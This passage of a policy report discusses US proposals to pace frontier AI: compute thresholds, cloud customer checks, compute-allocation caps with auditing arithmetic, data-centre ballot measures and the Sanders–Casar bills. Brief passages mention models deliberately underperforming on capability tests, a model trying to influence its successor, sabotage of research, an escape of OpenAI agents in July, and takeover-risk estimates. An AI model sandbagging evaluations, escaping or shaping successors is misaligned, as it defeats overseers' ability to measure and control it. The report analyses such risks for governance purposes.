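The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was just "a start". The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. An auditor who checks how a company monitors its training might well see how much compute the company uses, but would report to the board committee, which the accord does not require to tell the government.

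Congress had three substantial proposals before it in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they could reveal about compute:

- The FRONTIER Act began as a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and others in July. Its duties depended on the size of the developer and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These duties concern models and safety practices, not chips. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.
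- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model. By then the developer would have bought or rented the chips and finished training.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require developers to set and keep to bounds on growth in capabilities "or on inputs to the development of frontier models".

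The draft SAFE AI Act lets CAISI choose which inputs to limit, if any. Compute is the easiest input for a regulator to measure, so the act could become a law on computing power even without a fixed threshold. CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on compute without finding out how much each company used. Hashim and colleagues consider the act's 18-month delay its main weakness, although the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. A developer whose compute triples every year would have about five times as much 18 months after the law passed.

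### Making cloud companies identify their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so a government could also ask the cloud companies who is using it. The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to propose such rules for foreign customers. An American cloud company would have to report the identity of any foreign customer who used its service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and verify their customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but did not finalize it.

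The order's interim test for these reports had a gap. A training run counted only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign customer could have rented 50,000 H100s and completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days without meeting the second condition. The rule did not cover American customers, so Microsoft would not have had to report OpenAI's training runs.

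Researchers have proposed broader versions, modelled on the rules that make banks check who their customers are. A cloud company would record who ultimately owns a large customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises an alert at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, a 10²⁶ run takes

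**10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours**

A provider might set its first alert at half of that, about 35 million. A customer who split the run equally between three providers would use 23 million at each and set off no alert. Regulators could close this gap by combining the providers' records, but the cloud companies are competitors and would be reluctant to reveal their customers to each other. Splitting a run also makes it slower, because the chips have to exchange data over longer distances.

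The alert would work best for finding an unknown company that had started to use a lot of compute. It would help little in checking on Anthropic, whose 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 use 69 million chip-hours in about 13 days even if they only run inference. For customers that large, the provider would need to know what kind of work the chips were doing. Classifiers that look at signs such as power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. But nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work, as a developer secretly breaking a pause would have good reason to do.

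These checks would also miss companies that use their own chips. Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in their own data centres, so no outside provider could report them. The 2023 order covered such companies by requiring cluster owners to report too. The November 2026 export rule on rented chips also requires checks on customers, but it is not aimed at American developers.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

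Thresholds based on compute are attractive because a developer can work out the total before training begins, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. A high threshold also spares small companies, since few can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would be affected, which suggests that reporting would cost little compared with what those companies spend on chips.

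Critics doubt that the number of operations is a good enough measure of danger. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the thresholds in the US draft. A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold today will reach it in about 20 months. The law would then cover a growing number of developers whose models were well behind the frontier. Erben and colleagues therefore recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold but has no formula for doing so.

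Better training methods create the opposite problem. If methods become three times as efficient each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Raising the threshold to keep up with the frontier would exempt more of these models from reporting, but lowering it would leave regulators with many more companies to oversee.

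How serious this is depends on the threshold's purpose. A high threshold is adequate for learning about new dangers early, because the developers with the most compute will probably reach new abilities first, and regulators can study them there. But a threshold meant to keep a known dangerous ability from spreading has to fall every year. This is one reason some treaty proposals set much lower limits than any current law.

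A second objection is that developers can improve a model's results without a larger training run, by letting it compute for longer on each question. This counts as inference, which the thresholds leave out. Lawmakers have dealt with part of the problem by counting more kinds of training. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning, and the AI Act's preamble includes the generation of synthetic training data. Counting the computing used to answer customers would make little sense, because a popular model would pass any threshold without becoming more capable. Reports on clusters would help more, since they cover the hardware whatever it is used for.

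Distillation is harder to deal with because a distilled copy can have much of the original's ability but needs far less compute, so it may fall below a threshold that the original exceeded. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. A regulator can enforce such a clause against a company that admits to distillation, but would find it much harder to do so against a foreign company that had copied an American model through ordinary customer accounts. Defenders of thresholds can reply that a copy needs an original, so rules on the largest training runs would still slow the appearance of new abilities. That is a good argument for thresholds as part of a pause, but they would do little about copies of models already on sale.

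All these thresholds also depend on developers reporting honestly. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the figures. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 29 days at 40% of their peak speed and completes 10²⁶ operations. If it claims that the chips reached only 35%, the reported total falls to about 8.8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. An inspector who knew the exact number of chips and the dates could not disprove the claim without the company's logs, because 35% is a normal figure for a large run. A law could avoid this problem by counting every chip at its full peak speed for the whole run. This method would overstate the compute in honest runs, so the threshold would have to be about two and a half times higher, but an inspector could check the total using only the number of chips and the dates of the run.

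## Limits on how developers divide their computing power

A developer that reports every large training run and cluster can still use its chips as it likes. Since July 2026, several researchers have proposed limiting the share of a developer's compute that it may use to build more capable models. Companies could still buy chips and sell access to their models under such a rule, so they would probably find it easier to accept than a halt. But as they bought more chips, the compute they could use for research would also grow.

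### The staff letter of July 2026

The idea of pacing gained support on 28 July 2026, when an open letter came out with signatures from 1,134 employees of leading AI companies (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories later passed 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

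*Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

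The letter does not mention limits on compute or specify what would trigger a slowdown, how large it would be or who would decide. The signatories had different ideas about slowing down. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that companies must coordinate to slow. IFP objected that the letter does not specifically justify its claims that automated research is near, that it is dangerous and that pacing is a good response, though IFP still thought some preparation was worthwhile. In November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knew what pacing would involve. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

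### From a full pause to a 70% floor

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed early answer on 5 August. It had spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals and called them tentative.

The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is the full pause, in which developers would use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave any surplus chips idle. A company could still prepare by generating large amounts of training data before the rule began. The group sees the full pause as a stopgap until the government can run a more precise scheme.

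The milder rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results. Developers could meet part of the 25% by donating compute to safety nonprofits. That leaves 5% for capabilities research, which includes training, experiments and the AI systems that help with them. The cut would be severe, since OpenAI was using about half of its compute for research and development at the end of 2025.

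To project the effect, the group used the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating coding. The projection rests on three main assumptions:

- The rule starts once AI has fully automated software engineering. Team members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030.
- The published safety research also improves capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute would. The effective research share is therefore 10%.
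- Without the rule, AI would progress as two of the team members expect in their median forecasts.

On these assumptions the rule slows progress, but most of the added time comes while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer most of it to come later, because later models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research.

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a single cap on capabilities research instead of two minimums. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement. They illustrate a slightly looser limit with an imaginary developer:

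| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work later used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

### Checking the shares

Under the August proposal, auditors with access similar to a trusted employee's would check that work listed as outside inference was done for outside customers. The group thinks whistleblower interviews might be enough if the penalties for lying were harsh.

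Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also makes models more capable. The group would require companies to publish the code and results of research done with this part of their compute. A company that used it for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor, so auditors would mainly have to confirm that the company had published its work. However, companies might keep their best methods out of these experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety research less relevant to their newest models. The group would therefore start with a 5% minimum, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and allow some exceptions to the publication requirement, such as for code that reveals a model's design. The minimum could rise to 25% once the system worked.

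The 70% for customers has a loophole too, because reinforcement learning is mostly inference. A developer could sell inference to another company, which would use it to generate attempts at training tasks and then sell the best ones back as data. The developer could also train on its records of ordinary customers' conversations. In both cases, chips that count as serving customers would help build the next model. The group would make developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

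On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen describe the accounting in more detail. A developer would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip and for how many hours. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs, and anything that improved capabilities would count as capabilities research even if it also improved safety. The developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Each report would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute were really going to capabilities research, the chance of at least one such project appearing in the sample would be

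**1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%**

Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description. If only 1% of the compute were mislabelled, the chance would fall to about 26%.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A developer could do forbidden work on another company's chips, or misclassify it without quite lying. Some customers' contracts also bar the developer from keeping their text, so an auditor could not read what the chips had produced for them. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer capped at 15% could be using 21%, and one with the 5% allowance in the August proposal could be using 11%.

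Rules that never mention compute have a similar problem. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a developer could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even a rule delaying a company's internal use of a new model would require an account of all the company's chips. IFP wants the government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre to test the technology for this.

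### A fixed share of a growing supply

Suppose a developer has 2 GW of compute, about as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and its supply triples every year. The 5% it may use for capabilities research grows just as fast:

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 2 GW | 6 GW | 18 GW |
| 5% for capabilities research | 0.1 GW | 0.3 GW | 0.9 GW |
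| Share that would hold research at 0.1 GW | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

After two years, the developer would have almost as much compute for capabilities research as the roughly 1 GW that OpenAI used for all its research and development at the end of 2025. Limiting the share of compute that goes to capabilities research therefore does not cap the amount. The limit still makes a large difference, since a developer that spent half of its 18 GW on this research would be using 9 GW.

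Even 0.1 GW is enough for a large training run. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, it would run about 92,000 H100-equivalents. If the developer used its whole allowance for one run of 90 days, at 40% of peak speed, the total would be

**92,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

This is more than half the size of Grok 4's run. With 0.9 GW, a run could be about five times the size of Grok 4's, or larger if newer chips did more work per watt. But the developer would have no compute left for experiments during the run, so it would probably choose a smaller run.

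The rule would make it expensive to expand research without also expanding sales. To gain 1 GW for capabilities research, a developer would have to add 20 GW in total and use at least 14 GW of it to serve customers. Customers would pay for most of the expansion if they wanted that much computing power; otherwise, the developer would have to cut its prices or buy fewer chips. Research could thus grow only about as fast as sales, and no regulator would control that limit.

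The chips serving customers would also create an overhang. If the rule ended after two years and the developer was willing to turn customers away, it could go back to using half its compute for research. Its research compute would then jump from 0.9 to 9 GW.

### Possible repairs

A regulator could cap the amount of research compute instead of the share, for example at 0.1 GW for each developer. It would have to express the cap in operations rather than watts, because chips perform more operations per watt each year. An equal cap would cut the largest developers' research the most. If the regulator based each cap on past use, companies would have a reason to expand their research while the law was still under debate.

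The permitted share could instead fall every year, as in the last row of the table. The schedule would have to assume a growth rate, and a developer whose supply only doubled each year would have about 0.04 GW for research after two years, less than half of what it started with. The limit would also soon be too small to check, since 0.6% is a tenth of the error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve.

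The AI Futures Project's remedy is to measure what the models can do and tighten the limits on computing shares if they improve too quickly. Auditors would test both internal and released models, using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private tests. These tests would also detect progress from better methods rather than more chips. But like other capability tests, they would work only on existing models, and a company might train its models to do badly on them. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on research tasks and looking for signs of deliberate underperformance in the company's work.

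Restricting chip purchases would directly limit total computing power, but it would also leave less for serving customers, which the 70% minimum is meant to protect.

One argument for leaving growth alone is that it preserves the American advantage over China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He argues that this advantage will matter more than a lead of a few months as AI systems do more of the research. American developers that kept buying chips under a share limit would keep the advantage, and could move the chips back to research if China came close. The AI Futures Project expects China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, and it also relies on the United States being able to speed up again. The chips needed for that also create the overhang, so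 a country that fears a Chinese lead more than a sudden jump has less reason to want the repairs.

### Should customers or research give up compute?

The 70% minimum takes compute from capabilities research and protects customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) questions whether customers should have this protection. In his economic model, a developer divides a growing supply of compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe without reducing service to customers too much or delaying any capability too long.

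Moving compute from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Gan therefore finds it better to take the compute from customers if they would gain a lot from the finished technology. If they would gain less, it makes sense to cut capabilities research too.

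In Gan's baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research. If he is right, slowing capabilities research adds little once safety research has enough compute. But the initial probabilities are assumptions, and the results depend on how much useful safety research additional chips produce, which nobody has measured for the systems that matter most. Someone who thinks safety researchers mainly lack time would still prefer to slow capabilities research.

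### Using only older models for research

Another AI Futures Project proposal would bar companies from using an AI model in research until at least nine months after it finishes training. The group recommends choosing either this rule or the compute shares. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a much shorter version of the same idea.

The rule would slow progress most when models were improving fastest. IFP cites evidence that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a new model could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as a nine-month-old one. If the doubling time were half as long, the ratio would be about six. In IFP's projections, the rule therefore allows faster progress than the compute shares while models are weaker and slower progress once they are stronger. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development could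 accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

It would also give the public access to a model before the company's researchers could use it, and delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor. But it would not limit compute, so a developer could keep buying chips and use older models to help train larger ones.

Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as helping AI research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that it is also hard to say when training ends, since developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run. The commenter also worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. Public release during the nine months would provide some of that feedback, but not on how the model behaves when it does AI research.

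### Limiting risk instead of compute

The AI Futures Project thinks the best rule would limit risk directly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to disaster, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. A company could then move faster by making its systems safer. For example, it might choose a less efficient design that is easier to monitor, or withdraw a model it caught trying to influence its successor. The company would get no credit for either step under a rule that limits how it divides its computing power.

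The group illustrates the limit with a full-speed transition of 18 months, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. It supposes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at that speed, which regulation might reduce to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it suggests a limit of roughly 1% a month for each. If the risks are independent, the total reaches 40% after 17 months:

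**1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40**

If a slowdown stretched the transition to 30 months, the limit would have to be about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The group admits that even 1% is "enormously high" compared with aviation standards, but expects companies to have difficulty meeting it.

Its main doubt is whether anyone could run such a system well. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked, whereas a rule about compute shares is easier to apply equally. The assessors might also undervalue safety research that is useful only in the long run. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, is nevertheless most interested in this option. He likes the idea of a minimum for safety research, but sees "obvious problems" in defining it.

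### Who could impose the limits?

The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could already require pacing with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post replied that no federal statute mentions compute allocation, and that the Defense Production Act is meant to increase factory output, not to restrict data centres. The commenter expected a new law and the rules under it to take four to six years. Others answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, such as after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An emergency could speed up the law, but auditors and accounting systems would still take time to set up. Even the draft SAFE AI Act, which could allow such limits, has an 18-month delay.

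Companies could act sooner by agreeing among themselves. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged frontier developers to work together on pacing without waiting for a federal law. Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, suggests using a provision of the Defense Production Act that gives companies limited protection from antitrust law when they coordinate.

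However, developers can easily withdraw voluntary checks. The evaluator METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but only because the company allowed it. As another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post noted, a company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then narrow the auditors' access once the findings were likely to constrain its training. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry for this reason. The AI Futures Project wants to begin with a trial in which developers set aside 5% to 20% of their compute for safety research. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but all support a moderate trial.

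## Moratoriums on data centres and the Sanders–Casar bill

Unlike limits on how developers divide their compute, a moratorium on data-centre construction restricts the supply and leaves developers free to use what they have. In 2026, dozens of American towns voted on such restrictions, and several candidates for governor called for statewide moratoriums. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium in March. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause AI development itself.

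### Stopping construction and stopping training

A pause on training stops new models at once but lets hardware pile up. A complete halt to construction would prevent most of that build-up, but developers could keep training on the chips they already had. At the end of 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, went to research and development. Suppose construction had stopped then, and OpenAI had put all of those chips into one run of 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. The total would have been

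**870,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP**

This is about five times the size of Grok 4's run. A real run would have been smaller, because OpenAI's chips are spread across several data centres and it needs some of them for experiments. Still, the company could have kept training larger models for some time without any new data centres.

Better training methods would also keep increasing what those chips could do. If methods and hardware each normally triple a developer's effective compute every year, freezing the hardware would cut annual growth from ninefold to threefold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. Growth would slow somewhat more if better methods depend on ever larger experiments.

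A rule that stops only new projects would take longer to have any effect, because sites already under construction would still open. Owners could also put newer chips, which do more work per watt, into existing data centres.

### The November ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, according to most reports, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and 40 of the results went against the industry. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives this count, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also shows a single exception. The reports may not be independent, since *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) took the figure of 41 from CNBC.

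Other counts differ, partly because they use different criteria for which measures qualify. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* puts the number of measures at 45, while Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states. In all the counts, the industry lost almost everywhere. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centres. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracks only measures whose question is specifically about data centres, so it might exclude Harwood.

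The measures did very different things, as these examples from Trapnell's article show:

| Type of measure | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, Ohio | No data centres in the town |
| Size limit | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | No data centres that use more than 25 megawatts |
| Voter approval | One community in Wisconsin | A public vote on any development above $450 million |
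| Refusal of a site | Eldorado Valley, Nevada | Data centres stay out of one area |
| Advisory question | One community in New Jersey and several in Illinois | An expression of opinion that does not bind officials |

Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Some Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote, and all ten towns supported by the campaign group Conserve Ohio changed their charters to restrict large data centres. Ruddock reports that some of these votes rejected an existing project and others were precautions. Towns where residents had already organised against data centres were probably more likely to hold a vote, so the results do not show what the average American town would decide.

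Even the size limits allow substantial AI training. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s, so a site just below the 25-megawatt limit could run about 25,000. In 90 days, these could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the computation used to train GPT-4.

Statewide moratoriums would matter more to the largest developers. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for one to last until the legislature could pass restrictions. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, also want to pause construction. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, adopted the idea and won re-election. A moratorium in Georgia could easily delay OpenAI's Camellia campus, which was still being planned in the summer. A ban on construction in Texas would not shut down the chips already running at Abilene.

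The AI industry campaigned against restrictions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund whose network spent millions of dollars on the elections. He was therefore funding a campaign against limits on new data centres in the same year that OpenAI called for mandatory rules on when AI development should slow. Ruddock judges that the industry's groups achieved little with their spending.

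### What voters and sponsors objected to

Voters reportedly object mostly to the data centres themselves. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and concern about AI's economic effects, which is closer to an objection to the technology.

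Money was a common theme in the statewide campaigns. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of almost $3.3 billion, and the state's new Democratic senator, James Talarico, wants to end the exemption. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. In Georgia, where electricity bills had dominated the previous year's special elections, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities.

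The sponsors of the federal bills speak much more about AI itself. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the March bill as a "reasonable pause" in AI development to protect humanity. The sponsors also wanted to protect workers, communities and the environment, according to his office's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. By September, their main concern was loss of control. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders pointed to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. The announcement also cited promises that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each made to stop or delay work if their technology outran their safeguards.

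A local vote cannot show which of these motives voters had. Someone who fears superintelligence and someone who dislikes the noise of diesel generators would both vote for a ban in Granville. So might someone who uses AI every day but wants the data centre somewhere else.

### Do voters want to pause AI itself?

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a pause, believes they do. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that voters were objecting to more than power bills and new server farms. He notes that Hinojosa made a construction moratorium central to her campaign and unseated an established governor. Ruddock is more cautious, noting that one issue rarely decides a statewide election and that voters were also worried about the cost of living and corruption.

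Krueger's better evidence comes from opinion polls. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll from September 2026 for the claim that Americans favour a pause on AI development, and a *Politico* poll published on 16 September to show that the support crosses party lines. He also cites a CNBC article of 24 October for the claim that most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, would support American companies pausing by themselves until Congress acts. He gives no question wording, sample size or overall percentage for any of these polls.

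The wording of poll questions matters a great deal. A pause "until Congress acts" is temporary and has a condition for ending it, whereas Krueger wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium". Someone could easily support the first and reject the second. Answers might also change if the question mentioned a drawback, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. Support may have been unusually high in the September polls because they appeared soon after the reports of escaped agents, while the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

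In the only poll result specifically about construction, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres, according to Trapnell. The poll, conducted by Bowling Green State University in October, suggests that opposition extends well beyond the towns that held votes, but the question did not cover AI training.

This evidence makes it quite plausible that most Americans would accept some kind of temporary pause on AI. It does not show that this is why they voted against data centres, or that they would support a long halt. Polling the same people on both policies, and on their reasons, would test Krueger's claim much better.

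### The March bill for a national moratorium

Sanders introduced his data-centre bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its findings quote Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman on the dangers of AI, and include the 2023 pause letter.

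The bill would cover any data centre used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Construction and upgrades at these sites could not "commence or proceed", so work on half-built sites would have to stop too. Because the definition of a data centre includes its equipment, the ban on upgrades would probably also prevent owners from replacing old chips with faster ones.

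The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses due to AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres would also have to create union jobs, receive no subsidies, avoid raising consumers' electricity bills and win the approval of nearby communities. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Developers who proved that their models were safe would still have to wait for Congress to settle the economic questions.

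The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, including its energy use and the financial vehicles behind it. The department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines or prison terms. The reports would give outsiders a much better list of data centres than they can now assemble from permits and satellite images, but would not have to include the number of chips or the names of the developers using them.

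The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* reported that some Republicans and industry allies saw a moratorium as close to economic self-sabotage.

### The September bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released its text on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban and the pause.

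The definition of superintelligence narrowed between those two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later text covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

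The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act and about half of what it took to train GPT-4. The pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, with no deadline for either. Its length would therefore depend heavily on the president, who could delay appointments to the department or quickly fill it with people who wanted weak rules.

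After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves a company or revokes its right to operate.

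The bill's treatment of lesser abilities is less clear. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference matters because some models can already deceive people, so a strict ban might cover products now on sale.

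The 10²⁵ threshold would be difficult to police from outside. To reach it in 90 days at 40% of peak speed, a developer would need only

**10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3,200 H100s**

These would draw about 3 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. The department would have to rely on company records, inspections and whistleblowers, though the threat of prison might make employees more willing to report a violation.

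The sponsors' summaries include no limit on buying chips or building data centres in the United States, so a compute overhang could build up until developers had their charters. The March bill restricts construction but not training, so if Congress passed both bills, each would cover the other's main weakness.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who endorsed the September bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Some advocates of AI safety did not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban by one country.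 He was responding to the broader definition of 3 September, but the ban in the later text is also permanent.

Casar acknowledged that some critics object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

The bill had no number when its sponsors released it, and Fortune gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Both of Sanders's bills will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, whom Krueger quotes, wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of their agenda "on day one". Trump, who has rejected calls for a slowdown, could still veto such a bill.

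### Would a construction moratorium slow AI?

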